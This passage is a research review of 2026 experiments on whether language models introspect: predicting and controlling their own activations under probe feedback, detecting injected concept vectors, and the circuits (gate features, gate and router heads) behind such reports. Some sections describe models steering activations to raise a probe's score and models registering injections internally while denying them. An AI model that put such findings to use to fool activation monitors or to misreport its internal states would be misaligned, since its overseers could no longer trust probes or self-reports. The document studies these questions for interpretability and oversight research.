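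The comparison is not quite even, because the probes learned from 450 questions and the models saw only 30 examples. The table shows that the names contain enough information to match the models' accuracy, but not that 30 examples are enough to learn how to use that information. However, a language model starts with far more knowledge about names than a newly trained probe.

In another test, Singh and colleagues shuffled the moral labels before fitting the direction. The activations still have a definite value along the new direction, but it no longer corresponds to a moral judgement. Accuracy fell almost to the level expected from always guessing the more common label. The same happened in Llama-3.1-70B and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Control tasks for probes also use random labels to remove the link to meaning, but this test uses them to study how the model makes its reports.

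### Why the objection does not show that access is absent

Ji-An and colleagues infer that the model has privileged access to its activations because it can predict labels derived from them. This assumes, without saying so, that the model could not have predicted the labels another way. The input-only probes show that it could have, so the inference fails. They don't show that the model used this other way, and it may still have used privileged access.

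The models' failure with shuffled labels looks like stronger evidence against access, because they can no longer guess the labels from the text. But Ji-An and colleagues would also expect this failure, because they found that models are worse at reporting directions without a clear meaning. A better test would use a direction that explains a lot of variance but whose labels a simple classifier cannot predict from the text. The labels can never be completely independent of the text, because the model computes its activations from the text. Anyone with a copy of the model could calculate the labels, so privileged access has to mean an advantage over observers who don't run the model.

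Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues report a result that is harder to explain with the input-only probes. From 1,000 questions, they selected 356 on which Belief Dominance differed clearly between Gemma and Llama, and had each model predict its own levels and the other model's. Each was better at predicting its own. If one model's levels were simply easier to predict, both models should have predicted that model's levels better. Selecting questions on which the models differ can exaggerate the gap, as it can in Ashuach and colleagues' comparison of probes, but the result suggests that the reports contain something specific to each model.

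A model might get that information without monitoring, by starting to answer the question and basing its prediction on how readily each name comes up. Singh and colleagues call this self-simulation. It can give a model information that an outside observer lacks, without any second-order representation.

They also describe a more carefully controlled experiment, in which Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices for 100 imaginary clients. Each client gave random weights to five attributes of a product, such as a fridge, and the training data contained only the resulting choices. The trained models then stated how much each attribute mattered. The stated weights correlated with the weights revealed by the models' choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. Models without this training could not guess the weights, so the information did not come from the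 prompt. However, the trained models reported lasting preferences, not activations during a single run, and they may have recalled a description of those preferences stored during training.

A similar objection applies to the intervention with the supplied answer. If a model estimates Belief Dominance from the names in the prompt, adding an activation for "Fiat" changes the input to that estimate, much as mentioning Fiat more prominently would. The intervention shows that the activation influences the report, but the model may still be assessing the two companies rather than its own state.

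Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues accept that ordinary processing could produce the shift. They also point out that they chose the added activations using the same measure that defines the labels. The control with an unrelated name does not remove this problem, because one would not expect an unrelated name to affect an estimate about Fiat and Nissan.

Singh and colleagues argue that even privileged access would not establish introspection in the strong sense. A model that classifies a film review as positive uses activations that encode sentiment, but nobody concludes from this that it represents those activations as its own states. A model could report on Belief Dominance in the same way.

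### From reporting to control

Ji-An and colleagues also tested whether models can change their activations on purpose. After up to 256 labelled sentences, they told the model to imitate the behaviour of label 1 or label 0. In one version, the model wrote a new sentence. In the other, the researchers filled in a sentence from the dataset, whatever the instruction was. They measured the effect with Cohen's d:

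d = (mean for label 1 − mean for label 0) / standard deviation

A d of 0.5 means that the activations for the two instructions differ by half a standard deviation along the chosen direction. The effect increased with the number of examples and was largest for the moral direction. It was generally stronger in larger models and deeper layers. When the researchers supplied the sentence, the effect was much smaller, and in early layers it was close to zero.

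A model can write a sentence to match a label without controlling its activations. If it notices that the label-1 sentences describe kind acts, it can write about another kind act, and the words will produce the right activations. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) argue in *In-Context Neurofeedback* that supplying the sentence does not solve this problem. The model can still infer from the examples what kind of sentence it should write, and its activations may reflect that plan while it processes different words.

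Another result from Ji-An and colleagues counts against precise control. Labels based on an early principal component were usually less effective at changing the activations along that component than labels based on other directions. This would be odd if the model had identified the component and were adjusting it, but it is less surprising if the examples lead the model to change its subject or tone, which moves the activations along many directions at once.

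Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues looked for a more natural kind of control, in which a model detects a conflict between two answers and follows its instructions more closely. When they told Llama to trust the user, it adopted the user's false claim in 39% of cases with little internal conflict and 53% of cases with much conflict. When they told it to trust its own knowledge, it adopted the claim in 11% of low-conflict cases and 7% of high-conflict cases.

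They then added activations for both answers to cases in which Llama had chosen the stored fact. This flipped the answer in 10.3% of cases when the instruction favoured the user, and in 1.4% when it favoured the model's own knowledge. The researchers suggest that the model uses the conflict as a signal to follow the instruction. But an instruction to trust the user already pushes the model towards the supplied answer, so the added activations could more easily change the answer even if the model detects no conflict.

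### Keeping the sentence fixed

Aoki and colleagues designed a test in which neither the wording nor the examples reveal what the model should change. They told the model to repeat one given sentence exactly and to maximise a score, without explaining the score. A probe used the average activation on the sentence to estimate the probability p that it was, for example, positive rather than negative. The model then received one of three scores:

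- 100p, rounded down, which rewards activations that look positive to the probe;
- 100 minus that number, which rewards activations that look negative;
- a random number from 0 to 100.

Each session lasted 50 turns. The researchers used 256 sentences from film reviews, 256 from ETHICS and 245 true or false statements, and read the activations at five layers. After each turn, they asked the model to classify the sentence, but kept its reply out of the main conversation. If the model can control the activations, both the probe's output and the model's own classification should be more positive when positive activations receive a higher score.

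For film reviews, the probe's output at the middle layer rose under all three scoring rules, even with random scores. Repetition alone therefore seems to change the activations, which answers the concern that they cannot change when the sentence is fixed.

The researchers made 120 comparisons between the first two scoring rules. After correction for multiple testing, 45 showed a significant difference in the expected direction. Each cell in this table is out of 10, except for the totals, which are out of 30:

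| Model | Film reviews | ETHICS | True or false | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9 | 8 | 2 | 19 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |

All the effects were small, with d below 0.5 for the probe's output and a similar measure below 0.5 for the model's classifications. Telling the models that the score came from a probe on their activations did not help, and 38 of the 120 comparisons were significant in that version.

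Aoki and colleagues conclude that the models did not show reliable control. But the correction they used should limit false positives to about 5% of the significant results, or roughly two of the 45, so the feedback probably had some effect.

They treat success on this task as sufficient evidence of privileged control, but the scores may influence the activations. Suppose the probe gives a sentence a 70% chance of being positive. The score shown to the model is then 70 under one rule and 30 under the other. A high score resembles praise, which could make later activations look more positive without any attempt to control them. If most sentences start above 50%, this would produce a difference in the expected direction. This effect would also be consistent with the larger number of significant results for film reviews. Researchers could check this by showing the model scores recorded in a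 session with a different sentence.

Aoki and colleagues acknowledge that the weak results don't prove that models lack control either. A model has to vary its activations to learn which ones raise the score, and repeating one sentence may give it little opportunity. People in neurofeedback experiments often train for hours or days, and the connections in their brains change as they do, whereas a model's parameters stay the same throughout the 50 turns. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, October 2026) reported small control effects in three of ten models.

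## Whether models notice a change made to their activations

In the neurofeedback experiments, a model could often guess the right label from the text. Concept injection prevents this by keeping the text the same. Researchers add a vector to the model's activations and ask it whether it notices anything. If it answers yes more often with the vector than without, the text can't explain the difference.

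Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, introduced the method in work that Anthropic first published in October 2025. To make a vector for "bread", Lindsey gave the model the request "Tell me about bread", recorded the activation just before its reply, and subtracted the average for other words:

v = h(bread) − average h(other words)

Lindsey then told the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and, if so, what the thought was about. From just before this question until the end of the reply, Lindsey steered the model by adding αv to the residual stream at one layer.

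The test covered nine commercial Claude models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.1. Another Claude model judged the responses, counting one as a success only if it was coherent, claimed to detect a thought, named the right concept, and made the claim before mentioning the concept. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 did best, succeeding in about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. For Opus 4.1, that layer was about two thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials without an injection, the commercial models never claimed to detect one. Picking the best layer and strength afterwards inflates the 20% a little, but false alarms probably occur in less than 3% of trials, which is too few for this selection to produce a 20% rate.

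### Lindsey's four criteria

Lindsey counts a model's description of its internal state as introspective if it meets four criteria:

- **Accuracy.** The description is correct.
- **Grounding.** The description depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer because its training taught it to say so is accurate, but its description isn't grounded.
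- **Internality.** The influence does not pass through the model's own output. In one trial, Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of an unrelated sentence, and then remarked that this was odd. Any reader could have inferred the injection from the stray word.
- **Metacognitive representation.** The description comes from a second-order representation, and is not a direct translation of the state into words. A model steered towards "love" might complete "I am thinking about" with "love" without having registered anything about itself.

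The experiment tests the first three directly, but Lindsey offers only indirect evidence for the fourth. A vector for "bread" makes the word "bread" more likely, but it has no obvious connection to the word "yes", so some further step must turn the unusual activation into a claim of detection.

That step could be trivial if injected vectors simply push the model from "no" to "yes". Lindsey therefore injected the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions whose answer is no, and found no increase in affirmative answers. A vector for bread, for example, might also make the model more likely to talk about bread, and claiming a detection would give it a way to do so. But when the prompt invited Opus 4.1 to discuss any concept if it detected nothing, it still reported the injection in 18% of 50 trials.

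In another experiment, Lindsey filled in an out-of-place word, such as "bread", as the model's reply, then asked whether it had meant to say that, without asking about injections. Opus 4.1 usually called the word an accident. When Lindsey had injected the "bread" vector before the reply, it did so less often and sometimes invented a reason for having thought of bread. Injecting the vector after the reply had no such effect, so the model's answer seems to depend on its earlier activations. The effect was strongest when the vector was injected at a layer only slightly over halfway through the model, which suggests a different mechanism from the one behind the reports of injected thoughts.

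### Detecting a change without knowing what it is

A success in Lindsey's main experiment combines two things, detecting an injection and naming the concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that models can do the first without access to the content. They repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in two large open-weight models. The rates in this table exclude incoherent replies, and each range covers the different injection layers:

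| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False alarms without injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Claims to detect an injection | 3.6% to 53.9% | 4.3% to 31.7% |
| Names the right concept | 1.3% to 13.9% | 0.7% to 12.9% |
| Share of wrong guesses that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things. If the models had partial access to the concept, these guesses would probably be related to it, such as "milk" for "bread". But the grading weakens this evidence against partial access. The language model that graded the answers was told to be extremely lenient, so it may have counted many near misses as correct, which would leave mostly unrelated words among the wrong guesses.

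Three other experiments avoid this problem, at least in part:

- **Hints.** Lederman and Mahowald filled in the concept word as the model's acknowledgement of the instructions, in place of "Ok". This raised the rate of correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points in Qwen, but the detection rate by at most 11.4.
- **Timing.** Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into Qwen's reply. Correct ones appeared after about 15 words when the injection was in an early layer and 43 when it was in a later one.
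- **Stopping the injection early.** When the injection ended before the reply began, Qwen detected it about as often as before but mentioned the concept less.

Stopping the steering early reduced mentions of the concept only for injections at layer 45 or later. It made no significant difference at layers 20 to 40, which include the layer with the highest detection rate. For those layers, this is evidence against the natural explanation that continued steering gradually pushes the model towards the right word after it has claimed a detection. Some information about the concept must therefore remain in the activations from the prompt. Lederman and Mahowald reply that steering can have lasting effects on what a model writes without the model recognising them.

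They also found a bias towards "yes" that Lindsey's unrelated questions would not have revealed. At many layers, Qwen under injection was as likely to say that another model had received an injected thought as to say so about itself. Even at layer 30, where its claims about itself were most distinctive, in 29% of trials at one strength it said it felt as though it had hands. It also agreed in 16.3% of coherent trials that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than the rate for the real question, so the bias doesn't explain all the detections at that layer, but it probably explains some.

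### Changing only the prompt

Singh and colleagues, whose probes on input embeddings cast doubt on the neurofeedback results, accept that concept injection tests for privileged access. But they object that "someone changed my activations" and "something is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials. A model could answer correctly by detecting that something is unusual, without any information about where the change came from.

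They therefore added a third condition, "gaslighting", in which the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with a concept and that everything it wants to say relates to that concept, but they leave its activations unchanged. In the first version of the test, the model could report either an injected thought or no injection. As in Lindsey's study, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B seldom reported an injection in normal trials and often did in injected ones. Both models also frequently reported one in the gaslighting trials.

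Those errors could be due to the available answers, because the prompt does plant a thought in the model and the model had no option to attribute it to the text. The second version added that option. Llama-3.1-70B performed near chance and chose "activation intervention" disproportionately often. Gemma-3-27B, which had also reproduced most of Lindsey's pattern, failed too. Qwen3-32B also failed, but mostly by answering that nothing had happened. With this prompt it no longer reported most changes of either kind, so its failure is little evidence of whether it confuses the two.

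The Llama result is good evidence that the model's reports don't specifically track interventions on its activations. It doesn't apply directly to Claude, whose activations Singh and colleagues couldn't access. They don't claim that passing the test would establish that a model introspects. A model could monitor the content of its states without knowing where they came from, or it could distinguish injected vectors by some telltale property without monitoring anything.

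### Activations that show more than the answers

Many models don't report changes to their activations at all. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the activations of eight open-weight models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters while they worked on ordinary benchmark questions, then asked them whether anything had changed. Across 11,216 pairs of altered and unaltered runs, their answers were at chance level (AUROC 0.5007). In the two models with calibrated intervention strengths, linear probes detected the changes with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct always gave the same yes-or-no answer, though its stated confidence partly distinguished altered from unaltered runs (AUROC 0.647).

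Ferrara concludes that the information is in the models but does not reach their reports. The probes' success is unsurprising, because a vector added at one layer stays in the residual stream unless a later layer cancels it. It would be more interesting to know whether the model itself uses the vector to compute anything relevant to its answer.

Lederman and Mahowald found signs that models detect a change injected into their activations even when they deny it. They converted activations from intermediate layers into word probabilities, using the step that normally follows the last layer. In trials where the models denied an injection, the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times as high as without an injection. It fell again in the late layers. Injection lowered the ratio for unrelated questions whose answer was no, so a general push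 towards "yes" doesn't explain the increase.

Training may be responsible for part of this suppression. Chat models learn to deny having thoughts, and Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, suspected in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) that refusal training contributes to this. They removed the direction in Gemma3-27B's activations that makes it refuse requests. At a moderate injection strength, this raised the detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and the false alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%. A behavioural test of the original model would have badly underestimated how well it can distinguish trials with an injection from trials without one.

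### A default "no" that injection switches off

Macar and colleagues then looked for the mechanism. With 500 concepts and a stronger injection, the unmodified Gemma3-27B detected about 39% of injections. They replaced the output of one MLP at a time with its average from runs without injection. Replacing the output of the MLP in layer 45 lowered detection the most, to 24.2%. Replacing the output of an entire layer of attention heads had little effect.

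To see what the MLPs do, the researchers used transcoders, networks that approximate an MLP's output with a few active features. Two kinds of feature stood out:

1. **Evidence carriers** are most common just after the injection layer. There are hundreds of thousands of them, and each becomes more active as the injection in its preferred direction gets stronger. Some respond to particular concepts, such as geological terms when the vector is for "granite".
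2. **Gate features**, in layer 45 and later, favour the answer "no". They are most active when there is no injection, and the evidence carriers suppress them.

An injection therefore leads to a "yes" by switching off a default "no". When the researchers reset the gate features in an injected run to their values from a normal run, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the values from an injected run into a normal one, the model falsely claimed an injection in up to 25.1% of trials. Features that favour "yes" had no comparable effect. Ablating the evidence carriers roughly doubled the activity of the most important gate, as expected if the carriers normally suppress it.

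Models learn to answer "no" by default in post-training, the stage after they learn to continue text. The base version of Gemma reported an injection in about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. The post-trained version detects about as many injections but has no false alarms, so it gained the ability to answer "no" when there was no injection. In OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers published versions from several stages of training, this ability first appeared after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. The detection rate minus the false-alarm rate rose from −11.5 percentage points before DPO to +9.8 after it.

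This mechanism suggests why Lindsey's control questions might miss a bias. A model can deny that 1 + 1 = 3 without relying on a default of answering no, but it may have only that default to rely on when asked about an injected thought. A disturbance that weakens the default would then change only the answer about the injected thought, even if the model had no information about the injection. Qwen's claim to feel hands fits this explanation, since that question also gives the model little basis for an answer except the default.

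A single direction that promotes "yes" is not enough to explain the results. Macar and colleagues took pairs of well-detected concepts and injected the difference between their vectors, once with each sign. The model detected both injections in 23.3% of pairs. A single "yes" direction could produce a detection for only one of the two, because the injected vectors are opposites.

### Ten positions and one text

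A yes-or-no question is always vulnerable to biases of this kind. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) instead asked models where the change was. The prompt lists ten numbered words. The researchers add a concept vector to the activation at one of them, or at none, and the model must answer with the number or with "none". Since the text is the same in every case, a model can't find the position through a general tendency to say yes. The score uses only the logits for the first token of the answer, so the model has no earlier output to learn from, and no other language model has to judge the reply.

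The main results are averages over six versions of the task, with digits, letters or number words as labels, in normal or shuffled order. Guessing among the positions would be right 10% of the time:

| | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right position after an injection | 54.5% | 44.3% | 66.0% |
| "None" when there was no injection | 89.4% | 62.8% | 87.8% |
| The same, in the worst version | 73.3% | 13.3% | 50.0% |

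The models clearly had information about the position, but their accuracy on unaltered runs varied much more. With shuffled digits, Llama could locate a change without being able to tell whether there was one. It found the right position in 35.7% of injected trials, but it also named a position in 26 of 30 prompts where nothing had changed.

The accuracy after injection is for concepts chosen because the models could localise them well. The researchers tested the English words in each model's vocabulary and kept the 300 whose vectors the model localised best. They divided these into sets for training, validation and testing, and used different words for the ten positions in each set. The scores are therefore not just luck from the selection, but they don't measure how well the models would do with a typical concept. The selection may also help explain why these models succeeded when Ferrara's,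 of similar size, did not.

Zou and colleagues' selection of concepts for high accuracy also affects one of their controls. When they injected random directions of the same length, accuracy was 0.8% in Qwen, 6.7% in Llama and 0% in Gemma, and the models named a position about as rarely as they did without an injection. The researchers take this as evidence against a generic anomaly detector, which should respond to any large disturbance. But they had not selected the random directions for accuracy, so a fairer comparison would use unselected concepts, or the best of many thousands of random directions.

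The injections were also strong and early. In Llama and Gemma, they worked best at the output of the first layer, with an added vector five or six times as long as the original activation. This comes close to replacing the word with an input that corresponds to no word. Zou and colleagues found that replacing a listed word with the concept word, without any injection, gave an accuracy of only 1% to 11%, but one ordinary word among ten isn't conspicuous. An odd symbol in the list would test whether the models pick out strange inputs, much as the gaslight prompts did.

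### Gate heads and router heads

Zou and colleagues looked for the mechanism in the attention heads, using activation patching at the last token of the prompt. They first trained a program to pick the 32 heads in the middle layers whose outputs most affect whether the model names a position. These **gate heads** make up 3% to 4% of each model's heads. The researchers then tested them in two ways, on concepts and words that the program had not used:

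- **Gate-on.** In a run without injection, they replaced the gate heads' outputs with those from an injected run. The model named a position more often.
- **Gate-off.** In an injected run, they replaced the outputs with those from a run without injection. The model answered "none" more often.

On validation data, the chosen heads had larger effects than the same number of random heads from the same layers. This is more informative than finding heads with this effect, since the program searched for them. The separate searches for gate-on and gate-off also had 16 to 18 of their 32 heads in common, compared with about five to eight expected by chance.

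One or two **router heads** in a later layer carry the position of the altered word. In an injected run, they attend to the token just after that word. When the researchers redirected this attention to a different word, that word's position became the most common answer, although less consistently in Gemma.

The most informative test combined both groups. Starting from a run without injection, the researchers took the gate heads' outputs from an injection at one position, say 3, and the router heads' outputs from an injection at another, say 7. The models then answered:

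| | Position from the gate heads (3) | Position from the router heads (7) | Each other position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.9% | 38.0% | 1.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 37.8% | 4.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 4.9% | 40.1% | 2.0% |

Most of the remaining answers were "none". The reported position therefore depends on the router heads and hardly at all on the gate heads. But the router heads can't produce a report alone. When their outputs came from an injected run and the gate heads were set to their normal values, the models still answered "none" much more often than in an ordinary injected run.

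Gate heads also help explain why models localise some concepts better than others. An attention head multiplies the information at each position by a query, and the result determines how much the head attends there. The vectors for well-localised concepts changed this information 1.1 to 1.2 times as much as those for poorly localised ones, but the query picked up the changes 1.2 to 1.8 times as strongly. Whether a model reports a change thus seems to depend more on how well the change matches what these heads respond to than on its size.

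A difference between the tasks could explain why these results seem to conflict with those of Macar and colleagues, who found that MLPs matter and attention heads hardly do. In Lindsey's design, the injection continues up to the model's reply, so the disturbance is already present where the answer forms. In the ten-position task, it is confined to an earlier word, and only attention can carry information from there to the end of the prompt. Zou and colleagues did not study the MLPs. The two kinds of gate also work in opposite ways. The gate features push towards "no" unless an injection suppresses them, whereas the gate heads promote a report when an injection changes their outputs.

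### Is detecting an anomaly enough?

Zou and colleagues adopt Lindsey's four criteria and don't see anomaly detection as an alternative to introspection. If a change inside the model causes a correct report without passing through the text, they count this as introspective access unless the model merely translates the change into an answer. As evidence against mere translation, they cite the gate-off test, in which information about the position was available but the model did not report it until another group of heads enabled the report.

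Singh and colleagues also require a second-order representation for introspection in the strong sense. They describe a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation exceeds a certain length. The rule would be accurate, grounded and internal, but it involves no second-order representation.

The gate-off test doesn't answer this objection. Finding two separable stages rules out the simplest translation from change to answer, but a first-order process can also have two stages. For example, a burglar alarm with sensors in ten rooms and a master switch has one part that registers the room and another that controls whether the alarm sounds. Switching off the second part silences the alarm but leaves the information about the room intact, and nobody would say that the alarm represents its own states.

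Singh and colleagues admit that they have no direct test for second-order representation either, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state represent another. They suggest three kinds of evidence that would strengthen the case:

1. The signal generalises as its supposed content requires. A representation of "my processing is abnormal" should respond to many kinds of abnormality.
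2. Later processes use it as information about the model's own processing, for example to hedge an answer.
3. Researchers can separate the supposed content from the cue that triggers the signal, for example by comparing unusually long activations without an intervention and interventions without unusual length.

The results with random directions count against Zou and colleagues' models by the first standard, whatever they imply about generic anomaly detectors. A state that represented "someone changed my activations" should also respond to a large random change, but the models' answers did not. Lindsey found a weaker version of this limitation in Opus 4.1, which reported random vectors only when they were much stronger than concept vectors, and even then in only 9 of 100 trials. The experiment with the filled-in "bread" comes closest to relevant evidence for the second standard, because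 the model seems to use its earlier activations to judge whether a reply was its own. But it might do this by comparing the word with a stored prediction, which doesn't require representing that prediction as a state.

So the disagreement is partly about facts and partly about what counts as introspection. Both groups can accept that an internal change causes these reports and that the reports are often correct. The experiments so far do not show anything that a first-order process couldn't do.

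### Shared computation as a criterion

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, propose a criterion that is easier to measure. They call a report introspective only if it is faithful (it matches the model's behaviour) and grounded (it arises from the process it describes). They reason that if a report is grounded, the model should use some of the same computation to make a decision and to describe how it decides.

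They adapted the experiment in which Plunkett and others trained GPT-4o to choose products for imaginary clients. They used Qwen3-32B and trained adapters, which are small sets of added weights, to learn the clients' preferences. As in the original experiment, the training data contained only choices. After 1,000 training steps, the model's choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its descriptions of how it weighed each attribute correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. After 3,000 steps, the first correlation had risen slightly, to 0.92, and the second had risen to 0.83, so the model made similar choices but now described them accurately.

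On top of each version, the researchers trained 32 further adapters, each for one new client. They estimated how much each component of an adapter contributed to the choices and to the self-reports, then calculated the cosine similarity between the two lists of contributions. If three components contribute 5, 1 and 0 to the choices and 4, 2 and 0 to the reports, the similarity is 0.96. If they contribute 0, 1 and 5 to the reports instead, it is 0.04. The similarity averaged 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones. Contributions to both tasks peaked at layer 38 in the faithful models, while contributions to the choices peaked at layer 49 in the unfaithful ones.

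An intervention supported these estimates. The researchers switched on only the parts of an adapter that mattered most for one task and measured how much of its effect on the other task returned. Faithful adapters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than unfaithful ones to recover the same share of that effect.

Of the 64 adapters, every faithful one builds on the later version of the model and every unfaithful one on the earlier version, so the study essentially compares two stages of training. The later stage might share more computation between the tasks for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. A separate experiment makes this less likely. Qwen3-14B did not learn to describe its preferences when the researchers trained all 40 layers, but its descriptions were markedly better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. Where the preferences are stored therefore seems to matter, perhaps because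 the parts of the model that produce descriptions can only use what earlier layers provide.

The two groups' scores also overlap, so the measure can't show whether a particular model's report is grounded. Atkinson and colleagues treat high similarity as evidence of faithfulness but low similarity as inconclusive. A faithful model with a low score might be describing its preferences correctly through a process unrelated to its choices.

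This criterion concerns Lindsey's grounding rather than second-order representation. Singh and colleagues look for a process separable from the first-order one, while Atkinson and colleagues look for overlap. A model could meet both standards if it used the same stored preference for its choices and its reports, and a further step represented that preference as its own. Attribution similarity could reveal the shared preference, but it would be just as high without the further step.
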